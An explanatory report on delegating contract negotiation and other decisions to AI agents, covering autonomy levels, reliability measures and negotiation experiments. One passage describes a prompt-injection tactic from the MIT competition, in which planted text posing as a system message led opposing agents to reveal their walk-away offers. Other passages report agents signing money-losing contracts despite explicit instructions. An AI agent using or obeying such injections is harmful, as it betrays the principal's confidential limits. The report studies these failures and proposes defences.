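# Delegating contract negotiation, drug design and policy drafting to AI agents: how it works, what can go wrong and what oversight it needs

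## What it means to delegate a decision to an AI agent

An AI agent is a computer system, built around an AI model, that pursues a goal over many steps by taking actions as well as answering questions. Companies and public bodies have begun to use agents for work that trained professionals used to do, such as bargaining with suppliers, proposing molecules that might become medicines and choosing which to test, and writing first drafts of laws and regulations. The person, firm or public body an agent acts for is its principal. The principal delegates by giving the agent authority to make choices that take effect, instead of making each choice itself.

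The model behind an AI agent is usually a large language model, a neural network that developers first train to predict the next word in a text and then train further to follow instructions and solve problems. On its own, it takes in text and returns text. Developers turn it into an agent by surrounding it with ordinary software, called a scaffold. The scaffold gives the model tools, which are functions that search the web, query a database, send an e-mail or place an order. It also keeps a record of what has happened so far and runs a loop. In each pass, the model plans and picks an action, the scaffold carries it out and returns the result as text, and the model uses that result to pick the next action. In a negotiation, the agent might e-mail an offer at the end of one pass and begin the next when the supplier replies.

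### Advising, drafting and deciding

The same model can be used to advise, to draft for approval or to decide. Software that advises might recommend accepting a 4% discount, and the buyer then decides. Software that drafts for approval produces the whole contract, but the contract binds nobody until a person signs it. Software that decides sends the acceptance itself. These uses differ in how much still has to happen before the output commits someone, regardless of how sophisticated the model is. The last two can be hard to tell apart in practice, since a manager who signs every draft unread has in effect delegated the decision.

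Duet, in *Why autonomous AI demands a new model of organizational authority*, describes two agents that made decisions rather than recommending them. The startup Andon Labs set up an agent named Mona to run a café in Stockholm and another named Luna to run a shop in San Francisco. The agents set prices, managed stock, dealt with suppliers and hired staff. Mona ordered large quantities of supplies that did not match the menu it had designed, and Luna set prices that fitted demand badly. The experiment covered only two businesses and deliberately left out human oversight, so it cannot show how often such errors happen. It does illustrate why errors can do more harm when an agent decides than when it advises. If Mona had only recommended its order, a person could have rejected it before the café bought anything.

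### Five levels of autonomy

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, by Feng and colleagues, classifies agents between a tool that waits for instructions and a system that nobody steers. The levels depend on the role left for the user, who is the person or other agent issuing the request. The paper distinguishes autonomy from agency. Agency is the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, and it is limited by the agent's tools. Autonomy is the extent to which developers design the agent to operate without the user's involvement. An agent that can only call a calculator but runs all day without supervision has low agency and high autonomy. An agent that has many powerful tools but asks before using any of them has high agency and low autonomy. On this view, autonomy is a design decision, and developers don't have to grant more of it because a model is more capable.

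At level 1 the user is an operator, who plans the work and asks the agent for help. At level 2 the user is a collaborator, who plans and works in parallel with the agent and can take over at any moment. At level 3 the agent leads the work and the user is a consultant, who can give directions, pause the agent and ask for changes but may be unable to take over. At level 4 the user is an approver, whom the agent contacts only when it meets an obstacle it cannot resolve alone, such as a missing password or an action that needs a signature. At level 5 the user is an observer, who can read an activity log and use an emergency off-switch.

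Feng and colleagues illustrate the levels with an agent that researches and writes a report. Carried over to purchasing, drug design and rule-making, they might look like this:

| User's role | Supply contract | Drug candidate | Regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | Buyer runs the talks and asks for a possible counter-offer | Chemist picks the molecules and asks for a solubility estimate | Official writes the rule and asks for a summary of earlier ones |
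| 2. Collaborator | Buyer handles price while the agent works through delivery terms | Chemist and agent add compounds to a shared list | Official drafts the definitions, the agent drafts the reporting duties |
| 3. Consultant | Agent runs the talks and asks what faster delivery is worth | Agent plans each round of tests and asks which side effects matter most | Agent drafts the full text and asks which exemptions the official prefers |
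| 4. Approver | Agent settles the terms, buyer signs | Agent orders routine tests, chemist approves an animal study | Agent finishes the draft and its supporting analysis, official approves publication |
| 5. Observer | Agent signs the contract | Agent designs and tests compounds round after round in an automated laboratory | Agent resets a technical limit in a rule already in force |

The levels describe how the work proceeds, not who has authority over the outcome. The level 5 agent in the original example writes its report without help, but the report commits nobody to anything. A ministry could likewise let an agent draft a whole rule without interruption and still keep every decision about the rule, provided an official really reads the draft. Feng and colleagues point out that levels 4 and 5 carry similar risks if an agent needs only a single easy approval to take a risky action, and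 they count "meaningless rubber stamping" among the open problems of level 4. They also think that the risks of level 5 may outweigh its benefits in most cases.

### Why a mandate is always incomplete

Whatever the level of delegation, the principal has to state its goals to the agent. These goals, together with the limits and permissions the principal sets, make up the agent's mandate.

Economists have long studied what goes wrong when one party acts for another, which they call the principal-agent problem. For example, an estate agent who earns a small commission may prefer a quick sale to the best price, and the seller cannot easily observe how hard the agent tried. Contracts, monitoring and bonuses reduce this problem but do not eliminate it, partly because contracts are incomplete. Nobody can foresee every circumstance or write down what should happen in each.

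Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, see a close analogue in how developers build AI systems. In one common form of training, the developer specifies a reward and training adjusts the model to obtain more of it. The reward serves as the contract and is incomplete for the same reason. The developer can therefore be confident that the system optimises something without being sure what. Hadfield and Koh cite a case where researchers fine-tuned a model to write insecure code, and the model then also suggested that a user with marital trouble hire an assassin.

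A second gap arises when the principal gives incomplete instructions. Suppose a manufacturer tells an agent to buy 10,000 valves at the lowest price for delivery by March. The instructions don't specify payment terms, who pays if the valves fail, or what to do if a supplier offers a steep discount in return for five years of exclusivity. A human buyer would probably ask someone about the exclusivity. Similarly, "design a molecule that binds strongly to this protein" doesn't rule out molecules that poison the liver, and "draft a rule that cuts emissions at the lowest cost" doesn't specify whose cost to count. Hadfield and Koh argue more generally that specifying a person's preferences over a large set of possible choices is infeasible, just as writing a complete contract is.

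The comparison fits less well when a contract has gaps. Courts, trade custom and ordinary good sense help to fill the gaps in a human contract, but Duet argues that an AI agent by default brings none of the judgement, caution or personal stake of an employee. That probably understates the agent's judgement, since language models absorb many human conventions from their training text. But a principal cannot be sure which conventions a given model will apply. The research on this is unsettled. Hadfield and Koh cite experiments in which models behave like the consistent decision-makers of economics textbooks, and other work that disputes whether models have stable preferences at all.

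Writing a longer mandate helps with the gaps that somebody has thought of. Duet describes one format, the Agent Capability and Authorization Profile, a single record of what an agent may do, in which contexts, under what conditions and with whose oversight. For the gaps that nobody thought of, the principal needs some rule about when the agent should use its own best guess and when it should stop and ask. (A principal may also want a mandate that departs from its real preferences. Hadfield and Koh recall the old result in bargaining theory that it often pays to send a negotiator who is less eager for a deal than oneself.)

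### What makes a decision consequential

Level 4 relies on the agent to settle small matters itself and refer consequential ones to a person. Feng and colleagues concede that an agent may find it hard to tell reliably which actions are consequential, and they offer no test. Most of such a test could rest on four properties: the size of the possible loss, whether anyone can undo it, how many people it affects, and how long an error stays hidden.

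| | Supply contract | Drug candidate | Regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the loss | Usually in proportion to the contract, more if a missing part stops production | Research money at first, injury or death once people take the drug | Costs or lost protection across a whole sector |
| Can anyone undo it? | Often, by renegotiating or paying damages | Yes before human trials, while harm to a patient may be permanent | Slowly, through a new procedure, and past costs remain |
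| People it reaches | Two firms, their workers and customers | Nobody during screening, then trial volunteers, then patients | Everyone subject to the rule or relying on it |
| Time an error stays hidden | Until delivery or invoice, or for years in a clause that nobody has yet invoked | Months to years, until a test or trial exposes it | Often years, since nobody sees how things would have gone without the rule |

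The entries are typical cases, and single steps within a field differ more than the fields do. An agent that picks the wrong compound for a laboratory dish wastes a little money. If the same agent picks the wrong dose for the first human volunteer, the decision scores badly on nearly every row. The properties also interact. An error that stays hidden tends to become one that nobody can undo, since a buyer can cancel a bad order on the day it goes out but perhaps not a month later. Money alone is therefore a poor threshold for approval. A purchasing agent could stay under a $10,000 spending limit and still agree to a clause that gives away the firm's right to sue.

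### How reliable agents are on long tasks

How much a principal can safely delegate also depends on how often the agent succeeds. The best-known measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. For most of its software tasks, METR pays skilled professionals to do the task and records how long they take. Agents then attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a curve that relates an agent's chance of success to the time a human needs. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts the agent will succeed 50% of the time, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it predicts success 80% of the time. Both horizons refer to human working time, and agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete.

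METR's paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) put the 50% horizon of o3, then a leading OpenAI model, at around 110 minutes, and found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. By May 2026, METR's chart showed a 50% horizon of 16 hours or more for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model. Its 80% horizon was about 4 hours, a figure Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* takes from METR's chart. A principal who wants four successes in five instead of one in two must therefore delegate tasks at most a quarter as long, and even that success rate is low for signing contracts. METR publishes no 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty ones could distort the result.

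The figures are also less certain than they look. METR warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with that set of tasks. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times. This changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could shift any single horizon by a factor of 2.3 either way, so a 4-hour horizon could be anywhere from under 2 hours to about 9. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that difficulty for AI barely rises between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

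The larger problem for purchasing, drug design and rule-making is that METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and are self-contained problems that a program can mark right or wrong. In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), METR found that horizons for other kinds of work, including self-driving and computer use, grew at similar rates but differed in absolute length. It expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude, and it found that agents do worse on messier tasks. A negotiation is messy in this sense because no program can mark the terms.

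METR's newest work moves towards tasks that depend on judgement. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published an update in November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and Newsroom America's summary of press coverage, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), reports some of the results. According to the summary, METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The summary also describes newer models as "borderline above the bar" on test design, up from clearly below it a year earlier. The two findings on test design are hard to reconcile unless METR's bar is lower than usefulness, but both suggest that judgement lags behind coding.

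Success rates are also lower in records of real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, a November 2026 report on the company's own research, estimates that agents working alone succeeded at 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Success also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing certain kinds of code. Naam estimates from company data that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, which is 15 and 27 times shorter than the 4 hours on METR's chart. The comparison is rough because the models differ, the OpenAI figure includes Naam's own adjustments, and METR timed professionals who came to each task cold, where a specialist might finish up to ten times faster. Still, a principal would do better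 to treat a benchmark horizon as an optimistic figure for messy work than as a forecast.

### How errors compound over many steps

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) noted that agents often struggle more with stringing together a long sequence of actions than with any single step. One reason is that small error rates compound. If an agent gets each step right with probability 0.99, and its errors are independent and go uncorrected, its chance of completing *n* steps without an error is 0.99^*n*. That chance drops below 80% at the 23rd step and below 50% at the 69th. At 100 steps it is about 37%, so the agent fails at nearly two in three jobs of that length. To complete 100 steps without an error nine times in ten, it would need to be right about 99.9% of the time at each step.

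Real agents can do better, because they can notice and repair their mistakes. If the agent in the example fixed nine errors out of ten, its chance of finishing 100 steps would rise from 37% to about 90%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributes much of the growth in horizons to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes. The loop makes repair possible by returning failures, such as a program crash or a bounced e-mail, to the model as observations. Self-correction works least well on the errors that stay hidden longest, such as an unfavourable clause in a contract, because they produce no error message.

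Errors are not independent either. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, an agent running OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. When errors cluster like this, long jobs can be more likely to succeed than the formula implies. For example, an agent that gets every step wrong in one job out of a hundred, and every step right in the other 99, is also 99% reliable per step, yet it completes 99% of its jobs. But running a failed job again may only reproduce the failure.

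Agents can also do worse than 37%. A 99% success rate that developers measured on clean, short tasks may not hold against a supplier who is looking for weaknesses, or late in a job when the record of earlier steps has grown long. The formula also counts a run with one mistake as a failure, but a real agent carries on and acts on the mistake. If it reads a price per box as a price per piece in the third message of a negotiation, it may calculate every later concession correctly from the wrong figure, and a buyer who checked only those calculations would find no errors.

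## How AI agents negotiate contracts, and how well they do it

Companies have mostly given negotiation agents the contracts that nobody negotiated before. A large firm buys from thousands of small "tail-end" suppliers, whose contracts are each worth little. Walmart has more than 100,000 suppliers. According to *How Walmart Automated Supplier Negotiations*, by Van Hoek, DeWitt and colleagues, about 20% of them had signed standard terms, often without any bargaining, because hiring more buyers would have cost more than better terms were worth. An agent can make these negotiations worthwhile because it can bargain with many suppliers at once. Human Progress' *Contract Negotiation Bots Could Soon Be on Both Sides of the Table* cites an estimate of 2,000 simultaneous negotiations for a single bot.

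### From mandate to signature

Suppose a retailer needs packing boxes for the coming year and could buy them from another supplier for $100 a pallet. The purchasing manager first gives the agent a mandate containing the supplier's contact details and current terms, the terms open to negotiation (here the price and the payment date), a target of $85 and a ceiling of $100. *Capture savings*, a product page from the negotiation software company Pactum, describes a similar first stage, in which customers set rules, limits and conditions for escalation before the launch. The limits can differ by region or type of product.

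The agent then writes to the supplier and offers $84. The supplier, who may be a person typing into a chat window, asks for $96. The agent has to turn that message into terms it can compare with its mandate, then choose and write a reply. It offers $90 with payment in 15 days instead of 60, and the supplier accepts. The software fills the agreed terms into a contract for signature. Pactum says its system records every offer, counteroffer and decision, and passes agreements to the customer's purchasing system.

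If the supplier insists on $104, or asks for a clause that the mandate doesn't mention, the agent should hand the negotiation to the purchasing manager. Pactum says its system escalates anything outside the limits. The manager may also have to approve the final terms before anyone signs. Without this approval step, the agent decides the final terms itself, and companies differ on whether to require it. According to MIT Center for Transportation and Logistics' *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations*, a human expert approves the final agreement at the shipping company Maersk. Walmart lets software settle replenishment terms for frequently purchased, low-margin items without human approval.

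How well the limits hold also depends on which part of the software enforces them. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, note that systems such as Pactum and its competitor Arkestro give the agent contract terms, permitted ranges and fallback rules. Pungas (2025), in *How I Negotiated My Way To Being 'Most Valuable'*, recommends using the language model for the conversation and conventional algorithms for the arithmetic and limit checks. In that design, a supplier might still persuade the model to write that $104 is acceptable, but the conventional code would block the contract. Pungas is Pactum's chief technology officer and has a commercial interest in this design, though the experiments below give independent reasons for it.

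### Walmart and other deployments

Walmart licensed Pactum's negotiation software in 2019 for use with its tail-end suppliers, but Covid-19 delayed the project. DeWitt (2022), who worked for Walmart's international business, writes that he revived it, and Walmart Canada began a pilot in January 2021. Walmart adjusted the system using suppliers' feedback and then deployed it in three more countries.

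This account is only partly independent. Remko van Hoek and Mary Lacity are supply-chain researchers at the University of Arkansas, but their co-author DeWitt was describing his own project. The pilot predates the language models that Liang and Xu tested, so it is weak evidence about how those models bargain.

Reports of savings need similar caution. The MIT Center for Transportation and Logistics, for example, credits Vodafone with significant savings on maintenance and operations contracts. Unless someone independent has checked them, such reports are best read as claims by companies and vendors with a stake in the result. Even an accurate figure can mislead if nobody bargained over the contract before, because almost any bargaining would then produce a saving, whether or not the agent did better than a human buyer would have.

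By 2026, several vendors offered AI negotiation agents. Liang and Xu report that Arkestro, Globality and Fairmarkit handle procurement negotiations for Boeing, BP and other large buyers, and that Alibaba's Accio gives firms agents that negotiate supplier prices. Some newer designs add an agent that compares negotiations. MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *How MIT Students Taught AI Agents to Trade* describes a system in which an "Orchestrator" reviews every open negotiation and picks the deal most worth closing. A human supervisor then approves, modifies or rejects the deal, and the system records the decision for use in later negotiations.

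Buyers and suppliers both have reasons to resist AI negotiation. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Procurement in the Age of Automation* reports that buyers see negotiation as their speciality and worry about losing it. Suppliers want to compete on more than price, and those bidding against a current supplier often suspect that the buyer only wants their bids to push down that supplier's price. A teaching case, Thunderbird School of Global Management's *Pactum's AI Contract Negotiations*, also lists supplier relationships among the difficulties customers had. A savings figure for a single contract would not reflect any of these problems.

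### Surplus and the cost of delay

Bargaining theory offers a way to measure a negotiator's performance without relying on claimed savings. In the box example, the retailer should refuse to pay more than $100, because it can buy elsewhere at that price. Suppose a pallet costs the supplier $80 to make and deliver. The supplier should then refuse to take less than $80. These limits are the parties' reservation values. Any price between them leaves both better off than no deal, and the $20 gap is the surplus. The price determines only how they divide it. At $90 each side gains $10, while at $85 the retailer gains $15 and the supplier $5.

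A contract at $104 would be individually irrational, because the buyer would be $4 worse off than if they had walked away. The two parties together would still gain $20, so a measure of total gain can hide a bad deal for one of them.

Delay reduces the value of a deal. Economists express this with a discount factor, the fraction of its value that a deal keeps after each round of delay. With a discount factor of 0.9, a surplus of $20 is worth $18 in round two and 0.9² × 20 = $16.20 in round three. The box negotiation took three rounds, so at this rate the parties lost $3.80 by not agreeing in round one.

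The discount factor also affects who gets the larger share. In a model that the economist Ariel Rubinstein published in 1982, two parties take turns making offers, and each knows the other's discount factor. Let the buyer's factor be *b* and the seller's *s*. A buyer who proposes has to leave the seller only what the seller could get by refusing and making its own offer a round later, and the same holds when the seller proposes. Solving the two conditions together gives the share of the surplus that a proposing buyer keeps:

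(1 − *s*) / (1 − *bs*)

If both factors are 0.9, the buyer keeps about 53%, or $10.50 of the $20. If the seller's factor drops to 0.4, the buyer keeps about 94%, because an impatient seller will accept much less to avoid another round. In both cases the parties agree immediately, since each can work out in advance what it would get by waiting.

### Testing agents against bargaining theory

Liang and Xu used a harder version of this problem, in which one party knows something the other does not. A seller produces goods for $30 each, and a buyer resells them for $60 each. The two negotiate a quantity and a total payment, taking turns for at most ten rounds. The buyer knows whether demand will be high (80 units on average) or low (40 on average), while the seller knows only that both are equally likely. A buyer with high demand has a reason to pretend that demand is low, since a seller who knew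 the truth could ask for more.

The benchmark is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, which economists had already worked out for the version of this game in which the seller opens. In this equilibrium, neither side could do better by changing its strategy, given its beliefs, and each side updates those beliefs correctly from the other's offers. If the buyer opens, its order reveals the level of demand and the parties agree in round one. If the seller opens, it makes an offer that only a high-demand buyer accepts, and a low-demand buyer makes a counteroffer that leads to agreement in round two. Averaged over all cases, agreement takes 1.25 rounds.

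Liang and Xu tested nine models, with a flagship, a mid-tier and an older baseline model from each of OpenAI, Google and Alibaba (Qwen). They ran 9,840 negotiations between agents. In the core set of 2,160, each model bargained with a copy of itself. The prompts contained the pay-off formulas, the demand figures, both sides' discount factors and an instruction to reject any contract that would lose money, but they didn't specify what to offer.

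In the core set, the agents reached agreement in 98.9% of negotiations, and their contracts captured 95.4% of the available surplus. The high agreement rate is weak evidence of skill, because every negotiation had a surplus to share and neither party had an alternative deal. An agent that always accepted the first offer would have scored 100%. The share of surplus captured is more informative, and it rose from 91.0% for baseline models to 96.4% for mid-tier models and 98.9% for flagships. Most of the lost surplus came from agreements on an inefficient quantity, and about a quarter came from failed talks.

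The agents were slow, however, taking 2.98 rounds on average, partly because of their opening offers. Buyers who made the first offer asked for about 78 units when demand was high and 42 when it was low, close to what the theory predicts. Sellers who made the first offer proposed 60.5 units on average, roughly midway between the two levels of demand and too far from either to suit the buyer. Flagship models took longer than baseline models (3.25 rounds compared with 2.75), apparently because they tried more proposals in search of a better contract.

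When Liang and Xu applied the discount factors, delay alone destroyed 21 to 34% of the available surplus, depending on how patient the parties were. Discounting also changed the ranking of the models. Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older model that settled quickly, kept 79% of the surplus, while Qwen3-Max, the slowest flagship, kept 51%. The practical effect depends on how long each round takes. Two agents can exchange offers in seconds, and Liang and Xu treat the discounted figures as a stress test. But two extra rounds could take a week if each has to wait for a supplier's sales manager to reply or for someone at the buyer to approve a concession.

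Liang and Xu did not test people in their game, but *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026) compared people with language models in a different bargaining game with several players. The 216 people and several leading language models achieved similar total surplus within their own groups, but used different trading strategies. Statistical agents that the researchers built for the game extracted more surplus than either, with aggressive proposals that the other players often rejected. Language models may therefore be adequate negotiators but not the best software for negotiating.

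### Contracts that lose money

The most serious failures were individually irrational contracts. Baseline models accepted such contracts in 19.2% of negotiations, mid-tier models in 0.6% and flagships in none. Among the baseline models, the rate was 36.2% for GPT-4o-mini, 20.0% for Qwen2.5-14B and only 2.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the only one of the three with a reasoning mode, in which the model works through a problem at length before it answers. Liang and Xu do not attribute the difference to reasoning alone, because the two models without it were also the oldest in the study.

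Most of these errors were buyers overestimating their revenue. Under the study's assumptions, a buyer with high demand that orders 80 units sells about 76 on average, because some go unsold when demand is weak and the buyer can't sell more than 80 when demand is strong. At $60 each, those sales bring in roughly $4,560. A buyer that multiplies 80 by $60 expects $4,800, so a payment of $4,700 looks like a profit of $100 when it is an expected loss of about $140. The seller only has to check that the payment covers its costs, and sellers made fewer such mistakes (1.4% of cases, against 5.1% for buyers).

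The agents had explicit instructions to refuse these contracts. Liang and Xu cannot always tell whether an agent miscalculated, skipped the check or ignored the instruction, but the result for the principal is the same. Putting a limit only in the prompt is therefore unreliable, because some models fail to follow it.

Better models agree to irrational contracts less often, but they still do it occasionally. When flagship models from different companies bargained with each other, three of 1,440 negotiations (about 0.2%) ended in an irrational contract, each time with Qwen3-Max as the seller. A firm running 2,000 negotiations would expect about four losing contracts at that rate, and about twelve at the mid-tier models' rate of 0.6%.

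These rates describe models without the safeguards that companies put around them. Liang and Xu left out approval rules, databases for checking costs, escalation and human sign-off to measure the models' own bargaining. A few lines of code that calculate each side's profit would have caught every irrational contract in the experiment. In a real purchase the calculation is harder, because the firm doesn't know the exact demand distribution and a clause about liability or exclusivity has no agreed price. The experiment probably overstates how often a well-built system would sign a contract that a profit calculation could catch, and it provides little evidence about contracts whose flaws haven't been quantified.

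### Who gets the larger share

More capable models created more surplus but did not always get more of it. Within one model family, they did. GPT-5.2 got 52.3% of the surplus when buying from the weaker GPT-5-mini, which got 35.2% when the roles were reversed. GPT-5.2 also earned more as a seller, averaging $931 to GPT-5-mini's $680, partly because GPT-5.2 held out longer. Liang and Xu recount that stronger agents also got better terms in Anthropic's *Project Deal*, a trial in which employees' agents struck 186 deals over personal belongings.

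Across companies the pattern broke down. The table shows the buyer's share for each pairing of flagship models, from Liang and Xu's results. (The share for Qwen3-Max buying from GPT-5.2 follows from the other figures they report.)

| Buyer | GPT-5.2 sells | Gemini 3 Pro sells | Qwen3-Max sells |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 38% | 43% | 66% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 54% | 54% | 79% |
| Qwen3-Max | 59% | 61% | 91% |

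Qwen3-Max was the worst seller against every buyer. When it bargained with itself, the buyer took 91% of the surplus because the seller gave too much away. The models' written reasoning is consistent with this. Gemini 3 Pro typically opened by claiming 82 to 92% of the surplus, and GPT-5.2 reasoned about fair splits, while Qwen3-Max as a seller tended to answer with its costs plus a margin.

Liang and Xu conclude that Gemini 3 Pro was the strongest of the three models when different companies' models negotiated with each other, because it averaged 67% as a buyer and 48% as a seller. But these averages cover different opponents. Gemini 3 Pro's buyer average includes talks with Qwen3-Max, a soft seller, whereas Qwen3-Max faced that seller only in the separate self-play set. With the seller held constant, Qwen3-Max was the best buyer every time. A more cautious conclusion is that a model can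 be strong in one role and weak in the other, and that a firm should test the pairing it expects to face. Liang and Xu acknowledge that the rankings will change as companies update their models. They tested no models from Anthropic, Meta or xAI.

### Telling an agent how patient to be

Of the variables that Liang and Xu changed in the core set, the discount factors in the prompt had the largest effect on how the buyer and seller split the surplus. Buyers got 71% of it when the prompt made them patient and the seller impatient, and 40% when it did the reverse. In theory, those shares should be about 91% and 13%. All nine models produced splits closer to even than theory predicts.

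The four factors in Liang and Xu's analysis explain only about 15% of the total variation in the buyer's share. They report that patience accounts for 90% of this explained variation, which is about 14% of the total. The other 85% or so comes from differences that the analysis leaves out, such as which company made the model, and from randomness in the models' output. A principal can shift the average result by changing the prompt but cannot control any single negotiation this way.

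A firm's real cost of delay is fixed, but the firm can put any discount factor it likes in its agent's prompt, an option that a person bargaining for herself lacks. Liang and Xu tested whether agents earned more when the prompt stated the true factor. For sellers with a true factor of 0.9, all nine models earned the most on average when it did. Results for buyers were mixed, and five models did better when the prompt made them less patient than their principal. GPT-5-mini gained 234 on average when the prompt set its factor at 0.7, about 15% of the average surplus in the experiment. The reason is unclear, though quicker agreement may be part of it. With a true factor of 0.7, seven of the nine models did better as sellers when the prompt exaggerated their patience.

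There are two reasons not to base a purchasing policy on these numbers yet. Liang and Xu calculated the possible gain by picking the best of three settings after seeing the results, so the gain could not be negative and would probably be smaller on new data. Their statistical tests do, however, confirm that the setting affects pay-offs. More importantly, each agent saw the other side's discount factor in its prompt and had no reason to doubt it. A real supplier does not know how urgently the buyer needs the goods, and may not believe what the buyer's agent tells it.

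### The MIT negotiation competition

In a competition at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), participants wrote the agents' instructions, whereas Liang and Xu kept the instructions nearly constant and changed the models. Michelle Vaccaro, Jared Curhan and colleagues held the competition online in February 2025, with entrants from more than 40 countries. As Walsh describes in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, each entrant wrote a prompt and refined it in practice negotiations over a used lamp. The final agents then competed in a round-robin tournament, with scenarios ranging from the price of a piece of furniture to rental and employment contracts with several terms. According to Liang and Xu, 286 people wrote prompts, and their agents negotiated 182,812 times.

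The organisers scored agents on the value they created jointly, the value they claimed for themselves, the impression they left on the other agent and their efficiency. Agents prompted to be warm, meaning friendly and attentive to the other side's needs, did better on average, mainly because they reached more deals. Many entrants had expected a ruthless agent to do best. Dominant agents could get good terms when they closed a deal, but their talks broke down more often.

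MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) gives an example of each. An agent called "The Art of the Deal" was told that only winning mattered, and other agents walked away from it so often that it also struggled to claim value. "Therapist 2.0" was told to build rapport above all else and then use what it learned to get as much as it could. It did well at both reaching deals and claiming value. The overall winner, "NegoMate", worked out its goals, ranked the issues and set its walk-away point before making offers.

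These results are correlations. Entrants chose their own style, and those who wrote warm prompts may have written better prompts in other ways. Each negotiation was a one-time encounter, whereas a supplier and a retailer may deal with each other for years. Curhan adds that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives, because that side will keep negotiating even if the other treats it badly. Many small suppliers to a giant retailer are presumably in this position.

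When Liang and Xu removed messages and let agents exchange only numbers, the agreement rate fell slightly, from 98.9% to 96.4%, and the broad differences between providers remained. Tone probably matters more in open-ended talks, where an agent has to find out what the other side wants, than in haggling over a quantity and a payment.

One of the most successful tactics in the competition was prompt injection, which relied little on negotiating skill. It means planting text in what another agent reads so that the agent follows someone else's instructions. Pungas won the prize for most value claimed with an agent named "Inject+Voss" that used this tactic. The planted text looked like a message from the system that ran the talks, and it led opposing agents to disclose the offers they were prepared to make. Inject+Voss then challenged any proposal that was worse for it than the offers the other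 side had disclosed. Pungas found that opposing agents tended to stand by the preferences they had disclosed, which made the disclosures more useful.

In the box example, a supplier that learns the retailer would pay $100 has no reason to settle for $90. A human buyer would probably recognise a request to reveal the ceiling as improper, but a language model is trained to follow instructions, and it receives the other side's messages as text alongside its own instructions. A partial defence would be to keep the ceiling out of the prompt, so that the model has no ceiling to reveal. Ordinary code could store the ceiling and give the model only the next offer it may make.

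The competition also ran on models that OpenAI made available in early 2025, before GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. Newer models may resist crude prompt injections better, but attackers may have improved too, so the share of agents that revealed their limits in 2025 is a poor guide to the share that would do so now.

### How the prompt writer affects the result

The competition suggests that the person who writes an agent's instructions matters as well as the model that carries them out. Imas and colleagues tested this more directly in 2025. According to Liang and Xu's summary, they kept the model the same and varied who wrote its instructions. The outcomes still differed substantially from one writer to another, and delegation amplified the differences between people.

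Weaker negotiators may not catch up with stronger ones even when every buyer in a company uses the same model, because the agent depends on the buyer for its goals, its limits and its idea of a good deal. A buyer who concedes too early may well write a mandate that lets the agent concede too early. Different people also leave different gaps in their mandates. A company could reduce the variation by having its best negotiator write one prompt for everyone, but that person's blind spots would then affect every negotiation.

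## What happens to prices and fairness when agents bargain with agents

When a retailer's agent wins a lower price from a supplier, the retailer gains what the supplier loses, and nobody else needs to be concerned. But if buyers and sellers throughout a market use agents, people with weaker agents may pay more than others for the same goods, and agents that set shop prices may raise them for everyone.

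### Anthropic's Project Deal

In December 2025, Anthropic opened a second-hand market for 69 volunteers among its San Francisco employees. Claude, the company's AI model, interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell or buy, at what prices, and how their agent should bargain. Each person had a budget of $100. The agents then listed items, made offers and closed deals on Slack. The volunteers could not step in or approve anything.

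Four copies of this market ran in parallel. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most advanced model. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. One of the all-Opus markets was real, and its participants met to hand over the goods. Its agents made 186 deals across more than 500 listed items, for just over $4,000 in total. The other three markets produced simulated deals for comparison.

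The choice of model clearly affected prices. Across all 782 trades in the four markets, Anthropic estimates that an Opus agent sold the same item for $2.68 more than a Haiku agent did, and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. Each gap is about a fifth of the median price of $12. One broken folding bicycle went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and for $38 when Haiku did. In the mixed markets, people with Opus also completed about two more deals each than people with Haiku.

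Participants barely noticed the difference between the models. They rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other), and the average was 4.05 for Opus deals and 4.06 for Haiku deals. They had seen their results from all four markets but did not know which model had represented them in each. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results, which could easily be chance. A survey this small could have missed a moderate preference for Opus. Still, a company that gives some customers a weaker agent probably can't rely on complaints to reveal the problem.

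Telling an agent to bargain hard had little effect. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but they had named asking prices about $26 higher, and the difference was no longer statistically significant once Anthropic controlled for asking price. Aggressive buyers did not pay less. These results are somewhat at odds with the experiment by Imas and colleagues, in which outcomes depended heavily on who wrote the prompt. This may be because the prices in a mandate matter more than its tone.

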